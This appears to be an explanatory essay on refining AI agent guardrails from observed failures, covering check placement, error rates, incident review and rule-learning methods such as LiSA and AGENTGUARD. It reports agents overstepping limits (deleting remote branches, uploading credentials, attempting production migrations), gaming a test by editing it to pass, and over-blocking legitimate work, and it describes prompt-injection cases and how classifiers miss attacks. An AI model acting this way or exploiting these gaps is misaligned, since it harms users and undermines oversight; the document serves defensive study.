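# Improving AI agent guardrails from observed failures while limiting the cost to users

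## What is an agent guardrail, and why is the first version never enough?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a user's goal by calling software tools. Each action it requests, such as looking up a record, sending a message or making a payment, is a tool call. A guardrail is a check outside the agent's reasoning that can allow, warn about, block or escalate an input, an output or a tool call. Teams usually ship a first set of guardrails, then change it after seeing it fail in use. A stricter guardrail, however, tends to stop more legitimate work as well as more harm.

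An online shop has a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A customer writes that her boots arrived with a split sole and asks for her money back. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and the courier's notes, calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount, and writes a reply. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an undated handbook whose examples use older models such as o1, describes an agent as a model with tools and instructions. The model runs in a loop until it gives a final answer or reaches a turn limit. A chatbot that only explains the returns policy is not an agent under the guide's definition, because it does not control the workflow.

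An agent can give a wrong refund even when no one is attacking it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes an agent that wrongly offers a refund after a hallucination, a misunderstanding or an ambiguous request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists violations to look for in customer service: refunding more than the customer paid, opening an account given only a name, making an exception because the customer pleads, and accepting a false claim of authority.

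In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five compact Qwen language models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Without a guardrail, the models took an action that broke the written policy in 9.7% of conversations, according to a judging model. The researchers treat this rate as approximate because the judge was the largest of the five models and also graded its own conversations.

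### Where the checks sit

A guardrail can check the customer's message to the refund agent, other content the agent reads, its tool calls, and its reply. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for its open guardrail library, calls these checks input, retrieval, execution and output rails, and adds a fifth kind that steers the conversation across several turns. NVIDIA describes input and output rails as the most common. *MAS-Guard* (2026) adds a check when a tool first becomes available to the agent.

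What a check can catch depends on where it runs. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. These instructions often arrive by a route that a check on the customer's message does not cover. Sankar and colleagues describe a retail exchange in which the agent follows an instruction hidden in a tool's output and bills the price difference to an attacker's gift card, without asking the customer. The customer's message was harmless, so checking it would not have helped. A check on the tool's output might have caught the instruction, and a check on the exchange call could have caught its effect.

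A refund agent moves money through a tool call, so a check on that call has the most direct control over the outcome. In the software described in OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a check that runs before a tool call can allow it, reject it with a message to the agent, or halt the run. A check that runs after the call can replace the result with a rejection message or halt the run, but by then the tool has already acted. Relying on input checks alone is risky because, by default, they run in parallel with the agent to save time, and the agent may already have used its tools when a check fires. A refund agent could therefore pay a request before the check blocks it. Developers can make the agent wait for the check, but this slows the answer.

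*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a design in which a check on the agent's reply is the final enforcement point before the user. This check can block a confidential detail or a false promise, but it cannot reverse a payment the agent has already made.

### Seven types, and what each one misses

OpenAI's guide lists seven types of guardrail. One type, the relevance classifier, flags messages outside the agent's job. The guide's example is a question about the height of the Empire State Building. The classifier would not catch a fraudulent refund request, because the request is on topic.

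A safety classifier looks for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and prompt injections. The guide's diagram shows one checking a message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and pay out $1,000, which is recognizable as an attack from its wording. A customer who falsely claims that an earlier refund never arrived uses no suspicious wording, and only the payment records would show that the claim is false. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) acknowledges that systems that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because the task has become as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

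The personal-data filter checks the agent's output for details such as names and phone numbers. In customer service, much of this information belongs in the output. The rules in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* explicitly allow an agent to share a customer's own booking number, email and flight details with that customer. A filter that only matches patterns can find a phone number but cannot determine whose it is.

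Moderation models flag hate speech, harassment and violence. They classify text, but the harm in an agent's action may not be in the text. *AgentTrust* (2026) criticizes Llama Guard, a family of content classifiers, for judging a command that erases a whole disk by the surrounding words and not by the fact that the command is irreversible. For the same reason, a moderation model would pass a politely worded theft and might flag an angry customer with a real grievance.

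Tool safeguards are tied more closely to what the agent does. The team rates each tool low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger a further check or bring in a human, and the guide suggests human oversight of large refunds. But because the rating applies to the tool, a $12 refund the shop owes gets the same rating as one it doesn't owe, and another check is needed to distinguish them.

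Rules-based protections are blocklists, length limits and text patterns. They are predictable and need little computing power, but they stop only the problems that the people who wrote them anticipated. The last type, output validation, checks that replies fit the company's brand and values. A reply can pass this check while confirming a refund the agent should not have made.

None of the seven, as the guide describes them, looks up the order. Sankar and colleagues argue that a well-formed action may still not be permitted, because permission can depend on the state of the shop's database, earlier actions and what the customer has confirmed. Their guardrail therefore takes its facts from the database and a log of the conversation's events, and disregards an agent's claim that the customer has agreed. It stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench. The largest group, 572, lacked authority, mostly because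 the customer had not confirmed the change or did not own the record, neither of which can be determined from the request's wording.

### Limits on what is possible at all

Guardrails differ from access permissions and sandboxes, although products often contain all three. A permission sets what the agent's account can do. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the sandbox sets technical boundaries, and a separate approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them (OpenAI, *Sandbox*). OpenAI (2026) describes running Codex internally with both, along with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

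For the refund agent, the equivalent is a payment system that refuses any refund above a fixed limit, such as $100, whatever the agent requests. OpenAI's article on prompt injection uses nearly the same example. Human support workers can also give refunds, and some customers lie to them or threaten them, so the company sets fixed limits in its systems to reduce the damage when a customer succeeds. The limit holds even if an attacker has completely fooled the model, but it doesn't prevent smaller refunds that the company doesn't owe, such as one for $60.

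*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a good argument for starting with such limits. Language models do not separate instructions from data, because they process both as text from which to predict the next token. Filters can therefore lower the risk of injection but probably never remove it. The post advises designers to concentrate on fixed safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and not to give a model privileged tools while it processes text from strangers. OpenAI's guide makes the narrower point that guardrails need to be combined with authentication and strict access controls.

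Limits can also make an agent much less useful. Sankar and colleagues tested a read-only set-up on a second benchmark, DTap, which measures resistance to attack. The agent could read the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to change anything. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9% of cases, down from 57.9%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on harmless tasks held steady in the telecom part, where those tasks required no changes. A refund agent with these limits would be hard to steal from, but it could not issue refunds. For the agent to do its job, the shop has to leave some dangerous action possible, and guardrails determine when that action is allowed.

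### The advice to start simple and revise

As a heuristic, OpenAI's guide recommends that teams start with guardrails for data privacy and content safety, add more in response to the edge cases and failures they meet in real use, and then tune them for both security and user experience as the agent evolves.

The first step is concrete enough, since the seven types supply most of what it needs, but it omits the refund agent's central risk. An undeserved refund is neither a privacy breach nor offensive content. Much therefore depends on the second and third steps, and the guide gives no method for either. It recommends human intervention early in deployment to identify failures and set up an evaluation cycle, but it does not describe how to turn a failure into a guardrail, how to test whether the new guardrail blocks honest customers, or how many blocked customers are too many. The company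 says it has found the heuristic effective, based on customer deployments, but it does not publish a measurement.

### Counting the errors

Tuning a guardrail for both security and user experience requires counting two kinds of mistake separately: false blocks, where it stops a legitimate request or action, and misses, where it lets a harmful or unauthorised one through. For an example with invented counts, suppose the refund agent attempts 1,000 refunds in a month, and the shop later establishes which ones the guardrail should have allowed.

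| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refunds | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Legitimate refunds | 38 (false blocks) | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate cases that the guardrail blocks, here 38 out of 950, or 4%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. Recall is one minus the FNR, here 80%. Precision is the share of blocks that were right, here 40 out of 78, or about 51%. Almost half of the guardrail's blocks therefore stop honest customers, even though it blocks only 4% of them.

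Precision depends on how common the harmful cases are. If only 5 of the 1,000 refunds were unauthorised and the guardrail kept the same FPR and recall, it would correctly block 4 and wrongly block about 40, so precision would drop to roughly 9%. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a check on 50 airline tasks, of which 24 required a refusal and 26 required the agent to act. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the same division into tasks the agent must refuse and tasks it must carry out. The near-even mix in *PolicyGuard* makes both kinds of error easy to observe, but a shop with mostly honest customers should expect far lower precision than such a test would suggest.

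F1 combines precision and recall in one score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It comes to 0.625 for the table. A second guardrail that wrongly blocked only 5 legitimate refunds but missed 25 unauthorised ones would also score 0.625. The shop would be unlikely to consider the two equivalent. Its preference would depend on how much it loses from a bad refund and from turning a customer away.

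All of these measures depend on knowing which refunds were legitimate, which is less settled than the table makes it look. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) cites audits of the τ-bench family in which small ambiguities in the policy rules changed whether an agent's conduct counted as a success.

### Why the first version falls short

Legitimate use is too varied to list in advance. According to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?*, many service requests are simple, but a meaningful share combine goals that depend on one another, fallback instructions and confirmations. The customer with the split boots may want an exchange if her size is in stock, a refund if it is not, and the discount code from the original order honoured either way. OpenAI's guide recommends agents for work that has resisted fixed rules, such as refund approval, so a team that follows it is unlikely to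 be able to list every permitted case.

Rules can still capture quite a lot of policy. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules covering 43 tools for their three service domains, and task success did not change significantly when the agent also received an explanation of each denial. But the rules covered only the part of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, and two of them were stricter than the policy itself. Those two rules accounted for 164 of the stopped calls.

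Attackers also adapt. According to OpenAI's article on prompt injection, early attacks could be as simple as a direct instruction inserted into a Wikipedia page. As models became better at ignoring these, attackers borrowed from social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible pretexts. One 2025 example was an email disguised as routine follow-up on a staff restructuring, which told the assistant that it had full authorisation. In testing, it worked half the time with one user request. A blocklist built from the earlier attacks would have been little use against it, and David C warns against blocklists in general because attackers can endlessly rephrase. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its browser agent, expects adversaries to keep adapting and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem.

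The agent also changes. With no guardrail, direct attacks in the DTap tests succeeded 40.3% of the time against one Qwen model and 74.4% against another, so switching models can by itself change how many attacks a guardrail has to catch. Adding tools or dividing the work differently among agents also opens gaps. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks only on the tools developers have attached them to. If the shop later gives its agent another tool, one that issues gift cards, the refund check will not cover it.

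## How do teams find out that a guardrail has failed?

A guardrail's log shows what it allowed and what it blocked, but not whether each decision was right. If the shop's agent starts issuing gift cards that no check covers, the log will show no problem. The team therefore has to learn about mistakes from incidents, from users who deny an action or complain about a block, from later review, or from people who deliberately look for failures. Each source reveals some kinds of error more often than others, so the errors a team knows about are not a representative sample.

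### Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses three past incidents from the log to explain auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier (here a language model prompted to judge actions) decides whether riskier tool calls may run, so the user does not have to approve each one. In one of the incidents, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub credential to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a production database.

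Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user authorised in order to serve the user's goal, for example by using a credential it found. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Prompt injection may divert it to an attacker's task. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice.

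The first two causes, overeagerness and honest mistakes, are hard to tell apart. Anthropic classes all three incidents as overeager, although deleting branches because of a misread instruction also looks like an honest mistake. Another example adapted from the log is ambiguous in the same way. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A team that uses these four labels will need a rule for such cases, or its counts by cause will depend on who filled in the log.

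The log influenced Anthropic's classifier, which the company tuned to overeager actions and honest mistakes because internal testing had supplied specific examples of both. This is a sensible use of evidence, but it favours failures that people notice. Someone will eventually look for a deleted branch, but there may be no visible sign that an injected instruction made an agent copy a file to an attacker. A log of agent misbehaviour also omits the time developers lose when a guardrail blocks a harmless command.

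### What the other channels pick up

**Denied actions** reveal dangerous steps before they do harm. Anthropic assembled a test set of 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or that were flagged afterwards. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it. Denials also miss the dangerous actions that users approve, which may be the majority. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), fewer than one in seven paid testers rejected a dangerous command planted among their permission prompts. Replacing the prompts with a classifier further reduces the number of denials, since users then see fewer actions in time to deny them.

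**Later review of flagged sessions** can find harmful actions that a guardrail missed and no user reported. Anthropic had a model regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using two scales. One measured severity, from 0 for a reversible local change, through 7 for deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for irreversible company-wide harm. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to distinguish actions the agent took on its own initiative from risky requests it carried out. The review covered only accounts that had opted in to data use, and it could not find harm in sessions the pipeline had failed to flag. A search for harmful actions is also unlikely to find false blocks, because they leave no harmful action to find.

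**Complaints, appeals and overrides** are the main source of known false blocks. A complaint from a victim can also reveal a harmful action that the guardrail missed. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a list of recently denied actions from which a Claude Code user can mark one for retry. The list omits actions that Claude Code blocked because the classifier returned no verdict, for instance when its response was unreadable. A retry doesn't prove that the block was false, since the user may be insisting on something dangerous.

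Successful appeals do establish a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta on content moderation, let R be the number of removals that a platform reverses on appeal and F the number that were wrong under its own policy. If ε is the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, such as goodwill gestures, then

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

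The bound holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, because cases that nobody appeals can only add to F. In the paper's example, a platform makes a million removals, tolerates errors in 3% of them, and reverses 47,000 on appeal. It has exceeded its limit unless more than 36.2% of those reversals were not real admissions of error. If it had reversed only 10,000, it could not conclude that it was within the limit, because many users whose content was wrongly removed might never have appealed. Confirmed reports of harmful content give a minimum for misses in the same way.

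Teams can learn even less from the number of blocks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a business customer, included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure doesn't support either claim unless someone checks how many of the denials were correct.

**Red-team exercises**, in which testers deliberately attack the system, reveal misses that ordinary use may not produce for months. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested the updated classifier on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic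 warns against reading 7% as the rate on real traffic. Attack sets like these also don't measure how often a guardrail obstructs honest users, because they contain only attacks.

**Audits of a random sample of allowed actions** can estimate how many misses the other channels leave out, because they don't depend on anyone having noticed a problem. They are poor at finding rare errors. In the earlier invented table, the refund guardrail allowed 922 refunds, of which 10 were misses. A random sample of 100 would contain about one miss on average, and roughly a third of such samples would contain none. Automatic detection of unfamiliar traffic can point reviewers to cases that are more likely to be misses, but those cases are no longer a random sample.

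Models can review far more transcripts than people can. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic had an earlier model summarise and grade several hundred thousand transcripts from training, and overeager behaviour was among the most common concerns it found. But a labeller's precision drops when violations are rare, just as a guardrail's does. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), if 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the positives wrong. People therefore need to check the positives before the team treats them as misses. An audit of allowed actions also can't reveal false blocks, so the team needs to sample the actions the guardrail stopped as well.

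### Why the visible errors mislead

Teams learn that a guardrail missed something only if harm or review exposes it, and that it wrongly blocked something only if the user complains. Users can instead rephrase the request, give up or switch the check off. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found signs of users giving up in public chat logs by comparing near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 model-and-log combinations with precise estimates, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, and Kireyev attributes the one positive estimate among them to persistent users retrying. These refusals came from chat models, mostly older ones, and some were presumably correct.

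A block can also be recorded as another kind of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines a public collection of failed agent runs on question-answering tasks. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a call by the coordinating agent, which crashed the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, and in 21 the collection attributed the failure to a different agent. The tasks came from ordinary research benchmarks, so the blocks were probably mistaken, although Wang and colleagues do not say whether they were.

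Blocking an action also makes it harder to tell whether the guardrail was right, because nobody sees what the action would have done. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a decision system can look more accurate than it is if the people it kept in jail would not have reoffended. When outcomes also serve as training data, the error can become permanent. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a gate gives an action a low score and suppresses it, so no outcome ever arrives to correct the score. Statisticians can adjust for the missing outcomes if the gate lets every kind of action through with some known probability. If it lets one kind through one time in 20, each outcome observed for that kind counts 20 times. Letting actions through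 for this purpose might be acceptable for edits to a scratch file, but it is too dangerous for deleting a production database, so people have to judge a sample of such blocks.

Suppose the shop counts only incidents. The team learns of half the guardrail's misses, through complaints from the card company or gaps in the accounts, and tightens the guardrail each month in response. In this invented example, a miss costs the shop $80 and a false block costs it $15 in staff time and lost business.

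| Month | Misses | Incidents the team sees | False blocks | Cost of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 38 | $1,370 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 76 | $1,620 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 152 | $2,600 |

Incidents fall from five to two, so each change to the guardrail looks like a success, but the total cost nearly doubles. By the third month, the guardrail blocks 16% of legitimate refunds. If one in 19 blocked customers complains, complaints rise from two to eight, but they go to the support desk and aren't counted as incidents. The team therefore sees the two remaining incidents as a reason to tighten the guardrail again.

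When staff mostly see false alarms, rules tend to loosen over time. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and the researchers estimate that 86.7% of exceptions remain in force after three years. Each exception may have been reasonable when added, but an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those that depend on a file path just by choosing a filename. An agent team that hears mainly from annoyed developers could loosen its guardrail in the same way.

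### From a report to a repair

When a developer reports that the guardrail blocked a push to the company's own code repository, the team first needs the exact input. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's on-screen denial notice shows the tool and the reason but not the command, while a hook, a small program that runs at each denial, receives the full input. The team can then rerun the guardrail on that input with the same software version and context. If the classifier was unavailable the first time, the team needs to fix an outage rather than a bad judgement. If the verdict changes from run to run, a single successful rerun doesn't show that the problem is gone.

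When a guardrail misses a failure, the team has to work backwards from the damage. *CodeTracer* (2026) does this for failed coding runs. The annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that produced the error, and then traces the earlier decisions that led to it. The origin can be much earlier than the damage. In the question-answering runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and in 37 of 88 runs it came before the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. These positions are approximate because Wang and colleagues used a language model as the annotator and report no check of its agreement with people.

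Next, someone has to decide whether the guardrail was wrong, which requires a written policy. For example, under the consent rule in Anthropic's documentation, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Labellers should judge the case on the evidence the guardrail had and the policy then in force. Agarwal and colleagues treat a reversal based on new evidence as a new decision, and an agent team that does otherwise will count changes of policy as errors. It also helps to write down what happened before choosing a category. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), three annotators described each of 200 failed runs in their own words before seeing the list of error types, so they could record failures that fitted none of them.

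Labellers will disagree, so the team should keep each person's answer alongside the final one. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models looked for the root cause of 1,496 failed runs. All three chose the same step in only 766 runs, and 384 went to manual review. Percentages can overstate agreement because some of it happens by chance. *AlphaDiana* (2026) reports 88% agreement between a model and human labellers, but a kappa of only 0.54. Kappa corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), which was high here because most error types were absent from most runs. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between two models, though two models can make the same mistake. If two careful people disagree about whether "clean up the PR" permits a force-push, the policy probably needs another sentence. Recording only the majority vote would hide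 that disagreement, and learning directly from user reports would add the users' own mistakes.

Failures with the same label can need different repairs. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification" and traced them to five kinds of cause, including invented facts, misread observations and a garbled task description. They judged that an independent reviewer of the evidence could have addressed 74% of all the failures in their study and a runtime policy 32%, but they did not rerun the agents to test this. Many failures also have little to do with what an agent is permitted to do, and blocking a badly formatted answer, for example, does not produce a good one. In *TRAIL* (2025), formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of 841 labelled errors.

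Anthropic's examples would call for different repairs. If the agent had no need to write to the production database, a narrower permission would prevent the attempted migration more reliably than a classifier. The "cancel my job" example suggests a need for a tool that lists only the user's own jobs and requires an exact identifier. A clearer instruction might have saved the remote branches, but instructions are a weak safeguard. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 impossible tasks in simulated computer environments, the model often used unauthorised workarounds even when its instructions discouraged them. A guardrail suits actions whose acceptability depends on context, such as a push that is routine when the repository is private but would leak information if it were public.

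A line of configuration may be enough to fix the developer's blocked push. Anthropic says that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context, and advises adding that destination to the list of trusted infrastructure. This is a better response to one company's missing entry than loosening the default rule for every customer. If users want a command to run without review in future, they can add an exception to the blocking rules. For a single action, they can tell the agent that they intend it and let the agent retry.

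In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. The company tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no fix that did more good than harm. It advises against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

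## How can a failure become a rule without retraining?

After a team confirms that its guardrail made a mistake, it must decide how broadly to apply the correction. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $180 because a customer falsely claims that a manager approved it by phone. The shop could block refunds whenever a customer mentions approval by phone, but that rule would miss a customer who falsely claims approval by chat. If the shop instead blocked every refund for which a customer cites an earlier promise, it would turn away customers whose refunds the staff really had promised.

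*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) automates the step from incident to rule, but the rule in its worked example is much broader than the incident. An agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. After deleting the copy, the agent writes a rule that blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user-level folders. The rule doesn't mention sensitivity, so it would also stop a developer from getting a copy of a harmless template. *AIR* reports that its rules prevented repeat incidents more than 95% of the time, but a rule can prevent repeats and still block a lot of legitimate copying.

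A single guardrail can block harmless actions and also miss dangerous ones. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) covers six weeks of work by three coding agents in a personal repository, where one guardrail searched shell commands for dangerous text patterns. It blocked a harmless documentation edit that only quoted a forbidden command, and the same false block recurred weeks later. It also missed some uses of `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, because the pattern matched only when `reset` came immediately after `git`, and other options can appear between them. The guardrail blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four force-pushes, but the paper does not assess whether each block was correct.

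### Broad policies and local exceptions

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from Google and Seoul National University, makes a rule's influence depend on the evidence for it. Its guardrail is a language model that answers "allow" or "refuse". LiSA adds written policies to the model's prompt without retraining it. It works in four steps.

1. **Collect reports.** Users report the guardrail's mistakes, and each report pairs a case with the answer the guardrail should have given.
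2. **Write broad policies.** At the end of the day, a larger model turns the new reports into at most three general statements, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". One statement from the experiments permits people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as event schedules. LiSA groups near-duplicate statements from different days and keeps one from each group.
3. **Add local rules where labels differ.** LiSA also groups similar cases from the reports. If a group contains both "allow" and "refuse" answers, a program writes a pair of narrower rules naming the details that differ. One group concerned telling someone that a man called Ben had attended an event. Sharing this was generally appropriate if the event was a public lecture, and inappropriate if it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs.
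4. **Retrieve what is relevant.** For each new request, LiSA looks up at most two broad policies and two local rules, and the guardrail checks whether each applies. If LiSA has nothing suitable to offer, the guardrail answers as it did before.

For the refund agent, a broad policy might refuse refunds based on a claimed promise, while a local rule allows them if the staff notes record the promise. This would work only if the guardrail can see the notes.

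Kim and colleagues justify adding local rules only to mixed groups with a simple bound. Let Pr(z) be the share of all requests that fall in group z, and η the share of that group that the guardrail should refuse. If one broad policy gives the same answer to the whole group, the best it can do is to be wrong about the minority, so finer rules can correct at most

Pr(z) × min(η, 1 − η)

of all decisions. If 10% of refund requests cite an earlier promise and 30% of those are false, finer rules could correct up to 3% of all decisions. If every such claim were false, they could correct none.

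### How much evidence a broad policy needs

A policy with one supporting report and no contradictions has been right every time, but so has a policy with ten. LiSA separates the two by estimating how low the policy's true accuracy could plausibly be. It starts from a uniform prior, under which every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s supporting and c contradicting cases, Bayes' rule turns this into a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and the policy's confidence score is a low quantile of it:

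Conf = Q_δ(Beta(1 + s, 1 + c))

Here Q_δ is the value below which the distribution puts a probability of δ. With no contradictions, the probability that the accuracy lies below x is x^(s + 1). Setting this equal to δ gives

Conf = δ^(1/(s + 1))

At an illustrative 10% quantile, one supporting case gives a score of 0.1^(1/2), or about 0.32, which means there is a 10% chance that the policy is right less than 32% of the time. Ten supporting cases give 0.1^(1/11), or about 0.81. Kim and colleagues use the stricter 5% quantile and let a broad policy influence decisions only if its score reaches 0.55.

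| Supporting cases | Contradicting cases | Share supporting | Score at 10% quantile | Score at 5% quantile | Passes at 0.55 (5% quantile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.68 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.63 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.76 | Yes |

A policy with seven supporting cases and one contradiction passes the test, while a policy with four supporting cases and no contradictions fails. Local rules skip this test because they are meant to show the guardrail that similar cases have different answers. Instead, the prompt gives the number of cases on each side. One mislabelled report and one correct report can therefore be enough to create a local rule.

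LiSA's initial counts also make the test weaker than the formula suggests. A new policy's initial support is the number of that day's reports with the same recommended answer, regardless of their subject. Suppose users report eight mistakes in a day, and in seven of them the guardrail should have allowed the request. Any "allow" policy the model writes that evening starts with seven supporting cases and one contradiction, so it passes at once, even if only one report concerned its subject. Later feedback can lower the score, but a team that borrows the formula would do better to count only reports relevant to the policy.

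The formula also treats cases as independent. If five developers on the same team report a correct block as a mistake because they dislike it, their reports provide enough support to start allowing the action. LiSA can set separate thresholds for "allow" and "refuse" policies, which would suit the shop if an undeserved refund harms it more than a false block. Kim and colleagues offer this as an option but do not claim to have shown that it controls the balance between the two errors.

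### What LiSA achieved in simulation

Kim and colleagues simulated deployment with three benchmarks. Two of them, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, test judgments about whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate, and the third, AgentHarm, covers harmful tasks for agents. The guardrail judged 50 cases a day for ten days in the privacy tests and 60 a day for five days in AgentHarm. At the end of each simulated day, LiSA received the cases the guardrail got wrong, with the correct answers, and updated its policies. The researchers then tested LiSA on a held-out set of 500 cases for each privacy benchmark and 116 for AgentHarm. To imitate unreliable users, they also ran versions with 10% or 20% of the reported answers flipped at random.

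They compared LiSA with three other ways of using reports. AGrail keeps a checklist of lessons, Synapse retrieves similar past cases, and their adaptation of ReasoningBank writes broad policies without local rules or an evidence test. The table gives F1 on the final day, averaged over the three benchmarks and five repetitions, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail.

| Reports mislabelled | Unadapted guardrail | AGrail | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA without the evidence gate | LiSA |
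|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| 10% | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.882 | not given | 0.933 |
| 20% | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.917 |

Broad policies work well only when the reports behind them are accurate. ReasoningBank beats Synapse by a wide margin when the reports are accurate but falls slightly behind it when 20% are wrong. A wrong report in Synapse affects only requests that resemble the reported case, whereas a broad policy can spread the error to many other requests.

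With correct reports, most of LiSA's advantage comes from its local rules, since F1 drops to 0.931 without them and only to 0.959 without the evidence gate. At 20% mislabelling, removing the gate lowers F1 far more, from 0.917 to 0.854. A gate based on the share of supporting cases, which treats one out of one the same as ten out of ten, scores 0.883. The amount of evidence therefore seems to matter as well as its consistency.

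These results come from benchmark simulations, which are easier than real use in at least two ways. First, the simulated users reported every mistake, whether the guardrail had wrongly allowed an action or wrongly blocked one. Real users report some kinds of error more often than others, which would bias LiSA towards the corrections they ask for most. Second, the simulated noise consisted of random flips, which are easier to withstand than a shared bias because they tend to contradict one another. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong.

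The F1 score here averages the scores for "allow" and "refuse" decisions, so its rise from 0.818 to 0.962 doesn't show whether LiSA blocked fewer legitimate requests.

LiSA also depends heavily on the model that writes the policies. When Kim and colleagues used Flash-Lite instead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, F1 fell from 0.962 to 0.915. Using a cheaper model saves little, because writing the policies takes only about 427 input tokens and 2,300 output tokens per report (a token is a short piece of text) and happens outside live requests.

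### Rules with built-in exceptions

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, York University, Canada, September 2026) limits when a rule applies by writing the exception into it. Dai and Wang started with 461 recorded runs in which a coding agent did something wrong, such as weakening a test or inventing a result. From each run, their system extracted the situation, the action, the outcome, the supporting evidence and the stage of work, and turned these into a rule with five fields.

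In their simplified example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent edits the failing test so that it passes. The resulting rule is:

- **When:** the task requires a fix to the source code, and a test exposes the bug.
- **Do not:** change the test to get past the failure.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly requires correcting the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again.
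- **Apply at:** project changes and validation.

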